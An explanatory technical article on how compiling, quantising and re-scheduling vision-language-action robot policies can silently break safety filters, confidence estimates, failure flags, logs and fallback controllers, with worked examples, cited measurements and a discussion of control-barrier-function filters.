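# Keeping safety filters, confidence estimates and fallback behaviour intact when robot inference is optimised

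## How robot policies run and what optimisation changes

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, the robot's own state and an instruction into robot actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which extend a model already trained on images and text so that it outputs movements. On a working robot, the policy usually runs alongside safeguards, which are components that check, limit, record or replace its actions. To make the policy run faster, engineers translate it for particular hardware, store its numbers with fewer bits, or change when its parts run. The robot can lose a safeguard in the process and still do its task as well as before. Tests of speed and task success can miss this loss because they do not exercise the safeguards. Few researchers have studied the problem directly on robots, so much of the evidence comes from measurements of policies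 without their safeguards, or of other kinds of model.

### One control cycle

Suppose a technician is working at one end of a bench, and a robot arm at the other end has been instructed to put a bowl on a tray. The arm's controller sends the motors a new command every 50 ms (20 Hz), and this fixed interval is called the control period.

In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLA models on two small computers suited to robots and split each inference call (one run of the model) into stages. The CPU first resizes the camera images, breaks the instruction into tokens and passes the data to the graphics processor. There, a vision encoder turns the images into tokens, a language model processes everything in one pass, and an action generator produces the movements, which the CPU converts back into physical units. The result is an action chunk, a short sequence of future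 actions. The models in the study produce 5 to 50 actions per call.

Before an action reaches the motors, a safety filter checks it against what the robot is allowed to do, and changes or blocks it if it would bring the gripper too close to the technician. A low-level controller, which runs faster than the policy, converts the actions that pass into joint positions or torques. After a few actions, the robot switches to a chunk predicted from newer images. In *VLALagBench*, a study of inference delay, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the open VLA model π0.5 predict ten actions at a time and execute five of them.

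### Why slow inference is a problem

Every control period sets a deadline for inference (*Beyond LLM Serving*, 2026), and a robot that misses it acts on old observations. Unoptimised models miss it by a wide margin. On the Jetson AGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer for robots, Xu and colleagues measured 77 ms per call for the fastest model and 6.3 seconds for the slowest. π0.5 needs about 1.4 seconds per call on the Jetson Orin, according to *EagleVLA* (2026).

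Action chunks ease this, because each inference call produces several actions. Xu and colleagues counted a model as keeping up if its inference time per action stayed under 50 ms, and 10 of their 19 configurations passed. But that criterion measures the supply of actions and is a poor guide to reaction time. Unoptimised π0.5 passes easily, taking 405 ms to produce 50 actions, or about 8 ms each. Playing all 50 takes 2.5 seconds, during which no new image affects the movement. The technician can reach across the bench well within that time, and only a component that reads fresh sensor data in every control period would detect it.

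If the robot stops and waits for each chunk, it also slows down. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes a UR10e industrial arm that executed 25 actions at 20 Hz and then paused for the next chunk. Its effective rate is roughly S / (L + SΔt), where S is the number of actions, L the round-trip delay and Δt the time per action. As the delay rose from 111 to 3,653 ms across different hardware and software, the measured rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0 actions per second.

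Wen and colleagues measured how delay affects task success. If the robot executes H actions per chunk and inference takes L control periods, the average age of the observation behind an action is (H − 1)/2 + L periods. With H = 5, that is 100 ms at zero delay and 200 ms when inference takes 100 ms. In simulation, with a plate moving at 0.1 m/s, the extra 100 ms cut π0.5's success at setting a bowl on it from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at grasping a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%, and with nearly stationary targets even 200 ms lowered success by only a few points. The experiment involved no people, but a hand moving at 0.5 m/s covers 10 cm in 200 ms.

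Average delay understates the timing problem. In *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, a survey of deployment problems, Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out that a VLA model which generates actions token by token rereads its weights from memory for each token. This traffic competes with incoming sensor data, causing spikes in delay that can make the robot miss control deadlines.

There are good reasons to optimise, and some of them concern safety. On the Jetson Thor, the full set of optimisations cut the latency of π0.5 from 318 to 44 ms (on a lighter workload than the 405 ms run) and that of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 from 119 to 46 ms. Both latencies then fit within one control period.

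### Compilation, quantisation and re-scheduling

Compilation translates a model into code for particular hardware, merging and reordering its operations. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* describes a build phase, in which the tool picks the fastest available routine for each layer and writes a program file called an engine, and a runtime phase that executes the engine. NVIDIA's *Layer Fusion Catalog* gives the example of merging a convolution, which computes weighted sums over neighbouring values, with a ReLU, which then replaces negative numbers with zero. If the convolution yields −3, the separate operations write −3 to memory, read it back and write 0, while the merged operation writes only the 0. The purpose of merging is to avoid the intermediate write, as *Hexagon-MLIR* (2026), on a compiler for Qualcomm chips, also explains.

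Merging is meant to preserve what the network does, but it introduces small numerical differences that occasionally matter. Xu and colleagues compared actions from two separately compiled copies of π0.5. The actions were almost identical on a typical frame, but on at least one frame the gripper command flipped between open and closed. Repeated calls to a single copy never differed by nearly as much. Compilers also have outright bugs, and merging is a common source of them. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports ten confirmed bugs in the widely used ONNX Runtime, five of them in merged operations.

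Quantisation stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish 16 values. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, an engineer can space 16 levels 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. Memory holds the integer 2 for that weight, plus one scale factor of 0.1 for the whole group. The numbers that pass between layers may also need ranges, which engineers choose by running sample data through the model (quantisation calibration).

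Task success often survives lower numerical precision. In *LoopQ* (2026), plain rounding of weights to 8 bits preserved success on all four VLA models, even in altered scenes, and plain rounding to 4 bits did so on the three that output continuous actions. Some 4-bit methods designed for VLA models lost 2.3 to 4.9 points in altered scenes, a loss that the standard simulated test, LIBERO, missed or underestimated. Losses can be much larger below 4 bits. *ActQuant* (2026) reports that plain rounding to about 2.6 bits per weight cut one model's success from 96.9% to 4.5%, although a more careful method at nearly the same size brought it back to 92.1%. Damage to safeguards is easiest to miss when success barely changes, because developers then have no reason to look further.

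Re-scheduling changes when parts of the system run, how often, in what order or on which processor. Suppose a chunk of five actions takes 250 ms to play and inference takes 100 ms. If the robot does one after the other, the arm moves for 250 ms and then stands still for 100 ms. With asynchronous execution, the robot starts the next inference while the arm is still moving. If it starts after the third action, the new chunk is ready as the fifth ends, so the arm keeps moving, but the robot must drop the first two actions of the new chunk because the time for them has passed. *EagleVLA* goes further and runs the large vision-language part once, then the smaller action generator several times.

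### The five safeguards

The safety filter at the workbench slows, redirects or blocks any action that would break a constraint, such as keeping the gripper at least 20 cm from the technician's hands. A confidence estimate is a number for how likely the policy is to succeed or to be right. It might be 0.9 with the bowl in plain view. If it falls to 0.4 because the technician's sleeve covers half the bowl, the robot can stop and ask. A failure flag signals that a component has failed, is failing or has produced an invalid output, such as a frozen camera image. The log records images, proposed and final actions, confidence values and flags, all with timestamps, so that someone can later work out why the arm moved as it did. The fallback controller is a simpler, trusted controller or stop routine that takes over when the policy becomes unreliable. It might halt the arm and hold the bowl level.

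These components depend on one another. A low confidence value or a failure flag often triggers the fallback controller, so even a sound stop routine is useless if that signal never reaches it.

Xiong, Chai and colleagues (2026) name the same five safeguards in *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking*, a white paper published in July 2026 by the AI infrastructure team at JDT with Tsinghua, Tianjin and Beihang universities. They argue that engineers should optimise and test whole functional modules of a robot system instead of isolated neural networks. They say acceleration must leave all five safeguards in place because reliable operation on physical robots depends on them. They would accept an optimisation only if it improves one measure without pushing any other beyond a tolerance fixed in advance, and they sketch three benchmark tracks for such tests. They present these as requirements and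 report no experiments showing that an optimisation damaged a safeguard or left the safeguards intact. The engineering advice seems sound, but the paper doesn't explain how a safeguard would be lost in practice or who would notice.

### Five ways to lose a safeguard

A safeguard is lost most directly when the deployed system leaves it out. Some fast backends replace the original program. FlashRT, which gave Xu and colleagues their largest gains, swaps the ordinary PyTorch program for merged routines on the graphics processor. If the old program also computed a confidence value or caught invalid outputs, someone has to write that part again. Speed measurements will not reveal the omission, because timing in that study stops when the action chunk is ready, before any filter would run. Optimisation also makes a safeguard's delay larger relative to the rest of the call. A 10 ms filter adds 3%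 to a 318 ms call and 23% to a 44 ms call. Similarly, image preparation in GR00T N1.7 grew from 12% to 39% of the call because no optimisation shortened it.

Optimisation can also leave a safeguard in place but remove its input signal. A monitor that checks the convolution in the example above for unusual negative values has no such values to check after merging, because the −3 is never written to memory. NVIDIA's build tool records which layers it merged, so developers can find this out if they check. Other shortcuts remove larger signals. DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning before acting, takes 142 ms per call instead of 2,396 ms when that reasoning is masked, but any monitor of the reasoning text then loses its input. Xu and colleagues caution that fast modes of this kind need their own evaluation of task success, and a monitor would need a separate evaluation too.

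Sometimes the robot still produces a confidence signal after optimisation, but the threshold applied to it is no longer suitable. An engineer may have studied the unoptimised reference model and set the robot to ask for help when confidence falls below 0.6. If quantisation shifts the confidence values, a score of 0.6 no longer indicates the same reliability. A new threshold can correct a simple shift, but it can't restore information the signal has lost. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) found such a loss in a vision-language model that answers questions about images and does not control a robot. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights lowered the model's accuracy only from 90.4% to 88.8%, but the chance that its internal confidence ranked a random wrong answer below a random right one fell from 95% to 80%.

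A safety filter can return a correct answer too late. A filter that needs 30 ms fits within a 50 ms period until it has to share a processor with a policy that now runs continuously. Xiong and colleagues therefore ask for bounded response times for safety routines, and Grover and colleagues list contention for shared accelerators as a cause of unstable control.

Finally, a faster path may bypass the safeguard. If a check runs once after each pass of the vision-language part, it would cover only one action chunk under a schedule like that of *EagleVLA*, which has several chunks per pass. Connecting the action generator directly to the motor controller to save a few milliseconds also bypasses the safeguard.

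The table gives the most likely loss for each safeguard under each optimisation. The entries are judgements based on how the optimisations work, because the robot studies above measured speed, actions and task success, but not the safeguards. The weakest entry is for logs under quantisation, where the danger seems small.

| Safeguard | Compilation | Quantisation | Re-scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
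| Safety filter | Left out: the engine contains only the neural network | Threshold no longer fits: the safety margin assumed the reference model's errors | Bypassed: actions already in the queue play without a fresh check |
| Confidence estimate | Loses its input: merging removes the internal values it reads | Threshold no longer fits: the numbers shift or become less informative | Too late: the estimate arrives after the chunk has started |
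| Failure flag | Left out: the error checks stay behind in the old program | Loses its input: a narrow number range clips the extreme value that would raise the flag | Too late: part of a faulty chunk has already played |
| Log | Loses its input: intermediate values never reach memory | Loses its input: rounding hides small differences | Too late: delayed entries pair an action with the wrong image |
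| Fallback controller | Left out: the new program has no switch to it | Threshold no longer fits: its trigger fires too rarely or too often | Too late: it waits for a processor that the policy is using |

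## When an optimised model counts as equivalent to the original

Before replacing the reference model with a faster version, an engineer has to decide what the two must have in common. The options are identical outputs, numerically close outputs, equal task success, and the same safeguard results on the same inputs. Acceleration work mostly relies on close outputs and task success. An optimised policy can meet both criteria while a safeguard gives a different result than it did with the reference model.

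### Four standards

Two models have identical outputs if every number matches to the last bit, for every input. This is rarely true of an optimised model and its original. Quantisation changes the numbers on purpose, and compilation changes them by reordering arithmetic, which affects how results are rounded. If a processor keeps four significant digits and adds 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 1000, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1001. Even an unoptimised program may give different results when run again on the same input. *Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of AI accelerators, reports that one PyTorch operation gave three different results when run 10,000 times on the same input on an AMD chip.

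Two outputs are numerically close if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. *Mind the Gap* uses a rule from the PyTorch and TensorFlow test suites, which treats values a and b as equivalent if |a − b| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |b|. When b is 1, the rule allows a difference of up to 0.0006. Robot studies usually report an average difference over many action values instead.

Equal task success means that the original and optimised models complete the same share of tasks. They may still complete them in different ways or fail different tasks.

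Two versions of a model have equal safeguard verdicts if every safeguard makes the same decision for both when they receive the same images, robot state and instruction. For example, the filter blocks the same actions, and the robot asks for help on the same frames. If f is the reference model, f′ the optimised one and g a safeguard that reads the input x and the model's output, then g(x, f(x)) = g(x, f′(x)). In practice, an engineer can only show that disagreements are rare.

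If the optimised model produces exactly the same outputs as the original, a safeguard that reads only those outputs and still runs on time will reach the same verdicts. A monitor that reads values inside the model can still fail if merging has removed those values.

### Why closeness and equal success are not enough

The workbench filter blocks any action that would bring the gripper within 20 cm of the technician's hand. If the reference model's action would bring it to 19.99 cm and the optimised model's action to 20.01 cm, the filter blocks the first and allows the second. The distances differ by 0.0002 m, which is well inside the tolerance above. Because the filter's verdict changes at a threshold, two models that agree to within any tolerance greater than zero can still get different verdicts on some inputs.

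This switch is harmless, since 0.2 mm makes no difference to the technician. If optimisation never moves the gripper by more than 2 mm, the verdicts can differ only when the reference action lies within 2 mm of the limit. That condition is hard to establish because most published errors are averages over recorded frames, and the error on a rare frame can be far larger. *LoopQ* reports a failure that the average error did not reveal. After quantisation with AWQ, a widely used 4-bit method, π0.5 had an average action error of 3.6% on held-out frames. In one set of simulated tasks, a single frame then pushed a value inside the model past the largest number that its 16-bit format can hold. The server crashed, and the remaining episodes counted as failures.

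An optimised model can match the reference model's success rate but warn of fewer failures. Suppose both versions complete 90 of 100 tasks. In nine of the reference model's ten failures, its confidence drops below the threshold beforehand and the robot stops to ask for help. The optimised model gives that warning in only four of its ten failures, so the technician faces six unannounced failures instead of one.

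*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that quantising language models turns right answers wrong and wrong answers right in nearly equal numbers, so accuracy barely changes even though many individual answers do. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If V of N answers change between right and wrong, and a fraction f of those changes are improvements, the score changes by V(2f − 1)/N. With 100 changes among 1,000 answers and f = 0.5, the score stays the same. When the answers are safeguard verdicts, the two kinds of change should be counted separately, because a filter that starts blocking safe actions slows the work, while one that starts passing dangerous actions can lead to injury.

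Changes are especially easy to miss in robot policies, because many different movements complete the same task. *LoopQ* reports that QuantVLA, a quantisation method designed for robots, shifted the actions of GR00T N1.5 by 15% without lowering success on LIBERO. A path that passes 10 cm from the technician's hand and one that passes 30 cm away both put the bowl on the tray, but a safety filter should treat them differently.

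Comparing decisions also requires a baseline, because ordinary changes flip a few of them too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present *ProCerDCL*, a method for checking compiled models. They found that simply evaluating inputs one at a time instead of in batches of 256 changed 4 of 25,088 decisions by a compiled digit classifier. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), on a small decision model, also measures how many decisions flip without quantisation. Only flips beyond this baseline count as damage from the optimisation.

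### NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 on the Jetson Thor

Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, a public tutorial, shows what engineers check in practice. A single script takes NVIDIA's policy through five stages:

1. Export writes each component, such as the vision encoder, the language model and the action generator, to a common file format called ONNX.
2. Calibration runs ten samples from recorded LIBERO tasks through the model and inserts the steps that convert values to and from low-bit formats.
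3. Building compiles one TensorRT engine per component, plus one for an intermediate result that the action generator reuses.
4. Verification compares the engines' output with that of the original PyTorch model.
5. Benchmarking measures the time per call.

The fastest version runs the vision encoder in 8 bits and most of the language model and action generator in 4 bits, with sensitive layers kept at 8. This cuts the time per call from about 126 to 40 ms. Compiling without quantisation cuts it only to 81 ms, and the rest of the gain comes from lower precision and a reorganised action generator.

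The verification stage reports a cosine similarity of 0.999743 for the final action. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point the same way. If the lists a and b have the same norm (overall length), the relative error between them is

‖a − b‖ / ‖a‖ = √(2(1 − cosine)) = √(2 × 0.000257) ≈ 0.023.

A score that looks almost perfect therefore permits an error of about 2.3%, and the error can be larger if the norms differ. For example, doubling every action would leave the cosine at exactly 1. The doubling would show up in the mean absolute difference, which the script also reports. The measured value was 0.009774.

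Neither the cosine nor the mean difference shows how the error is distributed across the values. Suppose a chunk has 16 actions of seven values each, and all 112 values are 1. Changing one value to 0.76 gives a cosine of 0.99974 and a mean difference of 0.002. That command is off by 24%, yet the chunk matches the tutorial's cosine and has a smaller mean difference. Nothing suggests that GR00T's error is concentrated like this, but the published scores do not rule it out. The largest single difference would show whether it is, at least for the frames tested.

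An optional step then runs both versions over five recorded trajectories and compares their actions with the recorded ones. The mean absolute error rises from 0.013069 to 0.015795, or 21%, while the mean squared error rises by only 5%. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so this suggests many small deviations and few new large ones, which is mildly reassuring for a filter. But the test compares each model with the recording, not with the other model. If the recorded value is 0.50, outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 have the same error. The results therefore support only the claim that the actions stayed about as close to the demonstrations as before, although the tutorial concludes from nearly identical plots that quantisation did not change the trajectory. The demonstrations, like the calibration samples, also come from ordinary LIBERO scenes, with no person reaching into the workspace and no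 camera freezing.

Much of the speed comes from fixing values that the original program could change while running, and a safeguard may depend on changing them. The engines accept only the batch size chosen at export. With the tutorial's batch size of one, a confidence estimate that samples several action chunks at once for the same image would need either repeated model runs or new engines. Intel's export of the same model can also fix the length of the token sequence to match the sample used for export, unless the engineer reserves 64 token positions for the instruction.

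The action generator starts from random noise and refines it in four denoising steps. The export precomputes everything that depends only on the step number and stores it as constants. Without a new export, a robot could no longer take extra steps when a scene is difficult, and a monitor could no longer check whether more steps would change the action.

The optimised program also captures the whole action generator as a CUDA graph, a recorded series of operations that the graphics processor replays as one unit. Ordinary Python code placed between two layers does not run during a replay, so a check written there would stop working, although the actions would look normal. Detectors that read hidden states from the vision or language component are more likely to keep working if they use values passed between engines, because those values still exist in 16-bit form.

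Finally, GR00T comes with a policy server, the program that receives observations and returns actions. It can serve only the PyTorch model, not the optimised engines, so the tutorial tells developers to run the engines in their own server process. A team that had added input checks, logging or an emergency stop to the bundled server would have to move them to the new one.

The tutorial checks actions and task success. It describes success as on par with the original but gives no rates, and it does not test any safeguards. That scope is reasonable for a guide to making a model fast, but a "PASS" at the end of the build does not show that the robot's safety functions still work.

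### Silent compiler errors

Compiler bugs sometimes produce a wrong program that runs without any error message. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined two years of reports about torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler. Of 2,542 candidate reports, 116 described confirmed bugs with a known cause that made a compiled model return wrong outputs with no crash or warning. Over one year, such bugs made up 19.2% of all high-priority PyTorch reports, just behind crashes.

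| Part of the compiler | Bugs | What typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 44 (37.9%) | The compiler translates an operation incorrectly, often for extreme values or unusual settings |
| Memory | 39 (33.6%) | A change to one piece of data fails to reach another that shares its memory, or code reads data in the wrong layout |
| Graph | 23 (19.8%) | The compiler misses part of the original program or reuses an outdated version of it |
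| Other | 10 (8.6%) | Wrong precision, unsuitable compiler settings, faults in outside libraries |

One of the graph bugs shows how compilation might break a safeguard. A test model kept a counter and returned the next entry of a list each time it ran, so six runs should have given 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The compiled model gave 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, because the compiler kept using an old copy of the program in which the counter no longer advanced. A single test run would have missed the error. Robots often use similar counters, for instance to stop the arm after five bad camera frames in a row. If such a counter were inside the compiled code and stuck at three, the safeguard would never stop the arm.

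In the study, five existing test tools together found only 26 of 77 reproducible compiler bugs, and none of the 15 graph bugs. The study's own tool, which uses a language model to alter existing tests, found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers have since confirmed. Because these are counts of reported bugs, they show which parts of the compiler fail but not how often a compiled robot policy is wrong.

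*ProCerDCL* tests how often a compiled model gives a different label from the original on the same input, which for a classifier is the standard of equal verdicts. It runs both models on random variations of a test input and stops when the evidence shows that the disagreement rate is below or above a chosen limit. Of 840 combinations of input and compiler, 817 passed at a limit of 0.1%, four failed and 19 were inconclusive, so compilers preserve most decisions even on deliberately disturbed inputs. Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the use. At that rate, a compiled safeguard that makes a decision every 50 ms would disagree with the original on 72 of its 72,000 decisions an hour.

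Real faults can be much worse and still hard to notice. Torch-TensorRT, which connects PyTorch to NVIDIA's compiler, had a bug in an operation that samples an image at points between pixels. The model used bilinear sampling, which blends the surrounding pixels, but the compiled engine used the nearest pixel. Halfway between a pixel of 0 and one of 100, it returned 0 or 100 instead of 50. On a digit classifier with 99.0% accuracy, the bug changed 52 of 10,000 predictions, so accuracy could have moved by at most about half a point. On slightly disturbed versions of 30 test images, the original and compiled models disagreed 6.5% of the time overall and 34% of the time for one image. After the fix, all 10,000 predictions matched. A second bug, in a vision transformer, changed 1,942 of 10,000 predictions, which any comparison on ordinary inputs would have caught.

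The number of test inputs matters as well. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 100 independent tests will miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An engineer needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Agreement on ordinary inputs is also weak evidence that safeguards are intact, because they have to work in unusual conditions. In another *ProCerDCL* experiment, a deliberate 20% error in one layer's weights changed only 1 of 1,000 predictions on undisturbed images, but once disturbances were allowed, the method rejected the faulty model for 16 of 30 images. The models in these experiments classified images and text, and the equivalent rates for robot safeguards are unknown.

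### When a NaN changes into something else

A processor returns NaN ("not a number") for an undefined calculation such as 0/0, and Inf (infinity) for a result too large for its number format. Almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so one produced early in a network usually reaches the output. A one-line validity check on the output can then stop the robot, but only if the NaN reaches it.

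A NaN that appears on one accelerator may not appear on another. *Mind the Gap* assembled 100,000 test models from pieces of about 4,000 real ones and ran them on five makes of accelerator. For some unstable inputs, the same operations gave NaN on NVIDIA hardware and Inf on AMD and Intel. On a Mac, an operation that only rearranges data sometimes turned NaN into zero. An AMD normalisation routine appeared to replace NaN with values interpolated from its neighbours. On NVIDIA and AMD chips, compiled models rarely disagreed with uncompiled ones, but most of the disagreements were switches between NaN and Inf.

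Suppose a network estimates the distance in centimetres between a robot's gripper and a technician's hand, and a fault makes the estimate meaningless. The result depends on the value the network outputs and how the engineer wrote the check.

| Value that reaches the check | Stop if the value is NaN | Stop if the value is not finite | Stop if the value is below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaN | Arm stops | Arm stops | Arm moves |
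| Inf | Arm moves | Arm stops | Arm moves |
| 0 | Arm moves | Arm moves | Arm stops |

A check for NaN works on the reference model but fails when the same fault produces Inf instead. The distance limit fails for NaN because a processor treats "NaN is less than 20" as false. Testing that the value is both finite and at least 20 catches the fault in all three rows. This kind of test can't detect the fault when zero is an ordinary value, as it is for a joint's speed, or when plausible interpolated numbers have replaced the NaN, because the faulty value then looks valid.

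Error messages can disappear in the same way. The AMD chip reported about 1,700 fewer attempts to read outside an array than the NVIDIA chip, and many of the affected models kept running and returned outputs that could be mistaken for correct ones. These tests, all run with randomly assembled models on data-centre accelerators and a desktop Mac, show that changing the hardware or compiler can disable a validity check, but they do not measure how often this happens on a robot.

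### Separating mistakes from rounding

When an optimised policy acts differently from the reference model, the cause may be a mistake in the new code or the expected rounding from using fewer bits. The engineer should fix a mistake, but has to decide whether to accept the rounding. *vla.cpp*, a program that runs eleven VLA models without PyTorch, tests for the two separately.

They first give both programs the same weights, images, instruction, robot state, settings and starting noise. Many policies produce an action chunk by refining random noise, so two runs on the same image can differ even without optimisation if the noise differs. When all these inputs match, a large difference in output suggests that the implementation is the cause, and comparing intermediate values shows where the difference begins. They assess lower precision separately, then run whole tasks to see how it affects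 behaviour. For each comparison, they report the relative error over all action values and the largest single difference, which would reveal the 24% error in the earlier example.

The method revealed the cause of a failure in SmolVLA, a small open VLA model. Its vision encoder converts the position of each image patch into a whole-number index and uses that index to look up a learned list of numbers. *vla.cpp* computed the positions at a different precision from the reference model, so some were converted to a different index, much as 2.999 and 3.001 round down to 2 and 3, and the lookup returned the wrong list. Position values were off by 32%, and the largest action difference was 1.97, enough to reverse the gripper command. The simulated robot put a soup container in a basket in 2 of 10 attempts. After the developers matched the precision, the largest action difference fell below 0.01 and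 the robot succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A model's actions can also change substantially without reducing task success. GR00T N1.7 normally refines its actions in four steps. With a single step, some action values changed by as much as 0.93, yet the model completed 99 of 100 tasks, compared with 98 with four steps. A safety filter would have received noticeably different actions in the two cases, and neither the action error nor the success rate shows how it would have responded. Running both versions with the filter on the same fixed inputs would show whether its decisions differ.

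GR00T N1.6 completed 88% of tasks in *vla.cpp* and 99% in PyTorch, and the developers have not found the cause of the difference.

Fixed inputs also help show how errors combine. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VLAQuantBench*, applied plain 4-bit rounding to different groups of layers in the action generator of π0.5, including the values passed between layers. Rounding the attention layers lowered success by 1 percentage point and rounding a group of normalisation layers lowered it by 5.5, but rounding both lowered it by 97.5. In another case, extending the rounding from 126 layers to 167 raised success from 7.0% to 70.5%. Replaying recorded observations with the same noise showed a matching fall in action error before the robot had moved, so the recovery came from smaller numerical errors and not from chance events later in the task. These extremes disappeared when the values between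 layers kept 8 bits or more. Still, an engineer who approves each optimised component separately can't assume that the assembled policy is equivalent to the original. Nor can an engineer assume that a safeguard tested with one policy will work with another.

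## Safety filters

A safety filter takes the action that a policy proposes and returns the closest action that keeps a constraint satisfied. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter returns it unchanged. Some filters are a few lines of geometry that run after the policy, while others are neural networks or read signals from inside the policy. Optimisation is a much greater risk to the second group, although any filter can become less effective if it runs late or not often enough.

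### The barrier condition

Most filters for VLA policies use a control barrier function, written h(x), which measures how much room is left before a constraint breaks. The state x includes the positions of the gripper and the obstacle. The value of h is positive while there is room, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the workbench, h could be the distance between the gripper and the technician's hand minus 200 mm. At every control step the filter requires

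h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x_k)

Here x_k is the state at step k, and x_{k+1} is the state one step later. The number γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets the share of the remaining room that the robot may use up in one step. If h starts at or above zero and every step meets the condition, h never becomes negative.

To find the smallest sufficient change, the filter solves an optimisation problem:

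minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x_k) · u ≥ −γ h(x_k)

Here u_policy is the movement the policy proposes, u is the movement the robot will make, and ‖u − u_policy‖² is the squared size of the difference between them. The gradient ∇h(x_k) gives the change in h per millimetre of movement in each direction, so ∇h(x_k) · u approximates the change in h over the step. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The linear approximation matters because the exact discrete-time condition generally doesn't give one, as Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*.

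Suppose the gripper is 250 mm from a still hand, so h = 50 mm, and γ = 0.2. The next value of h must be at least 40 mm. If the policy proposes moving 12.5 mm towards the hand and 5 mm sideways, the filter cuts the approach to 10 mm and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. It allows an approach of 8 mm on the next step and 6.4 mm on the one after, so the gripper slows as it nears the limit.

Sometimes no action meets the condition. If the hand comes 25 mm closer during one step, h falls from 50 to 25 mm, and the gripper would have to retreat 15 mm to bring h back to 40 mm. A gripper that can move only 12.5 mm per step can't do that. The designer has to decide in advance what the filter should do then. One published filter, described below, stops the arm, and another executes the policy's original action.

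### Geometric filters

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) placed a filter of this kind after π0.5. At the start of each episode, a vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way and a detector locates it. The filter then encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the two apart. They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they built by adding obstacles to LIBERO tasks, with 32 scenarios and 1,600 episodes. With the filter, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the robot less often knocked over objects that then hid or displaced what it needed.

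Solving the program took 0.356 ms per step. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle as long as perception is accurate and each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. Most of the remaining collisions came from errors in perception, and some from parts of the arm that the filter did not cover.

This filter needs only the proposed action and the geometry of the scene. Compiling or quantising the policy changes the actions the filter receives but does not move the boundary. Quantising the networks that locate the obstacle is riskier, because it could put the ellipsoid in the wrong place. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) measured how much misplacement a similar filter tolerates. The filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions with the ellipsoid 25 mm off, and 73% with it 50 mm off. A detector could therefore lose some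 accuracy without much harm, but naming the wrong object is worse. In six of 624 episodes the filter guarded the wrong object, though the overall collision rate, 22.44%, was the same as with correct names.

Agarwal also ran the closest published test of an accelerated policy with its safety filter active. The filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the obstacle as it moves. Across six simulated conditions, it cut collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes. On a laptop processor, 99% of barrier calculations finished within 2.2 ms. Agarwal then shortened each π0.5 call from 343 to 177 ms by removing an unused camera slot, trimming excess text padding and taking five denoising steps instead of ten. Agarwal did not change the weights, so the test did not cover quantisation.

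With an obstacle that moved 300 mm from its starting point, accelerating the policy barely changed the filter's protection, as the collision rate went from 22.44% to 22.92%. But task success fell by 4.2 percentage points and success without a collision fell by 3.5, both statistically significant. Without the filter, the same acceleration changed neither success rate significantly, so an engineer who tested the faster policy alone would have missed the loss.

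A likely reason is that π0.5 gets no information about the filter's corrections until it starts a new action chunk, so the remaining actions may no longer suit the arm's position. In *CrossSafe* (2026), a learned filter for several kinds of robot, the policy replans after every correction. Faster inference would make this replanning more practical, so optimisation could also improve how a policy and its filter work together.

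### Learned filters and quantisation

Some constraints are hard to express as distances. Nakamura and colleagues had a robot lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them, a task with no obvious formula for h. They trained a network, called a critic, to score each action by how far the robot would stay from failure if it took that action and then behaved as safely as possible. The filter accepts actions whose scores satisfy a barrier condition. The network's output determines the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, so any change to the network's arithmetic can move that boundary.

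*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) suggests how sensitive such a boundary can be. To choose a threshold for a fast vehicle's barrier network, the researchers measured the share of unsafe states that the network scored as safe. It was 1.70% at a threshold of 0, 0.076% at 0.1 and zero at 0.2. If quantisation raised every score by 0.1, a filter set to 0.1 would behave like one set to 0 and pass about 22 times as many unsafe states. This shift is hypothetical, but it would cause the same threshold problem as a shift in a confidence estimate.

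Safety filters whose scores change more smoothly should also tolerate quantisation better. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier to separate safe from failed states, the largest jump in its score between consecutive moments of a run averaged 1.2. A training method that penalised steep changes reduced this to 0.17, with about the same accuracy. They prove that, under mild conditions, limiting the steepness of this score also limits the steepness of the ideal safety value computed from it. If that value changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, a rounding error of size e in the state can move it by at most L × e. The benefit for quantisation is an inference from this mathematics, and the trained critic only approximates the ideal value.

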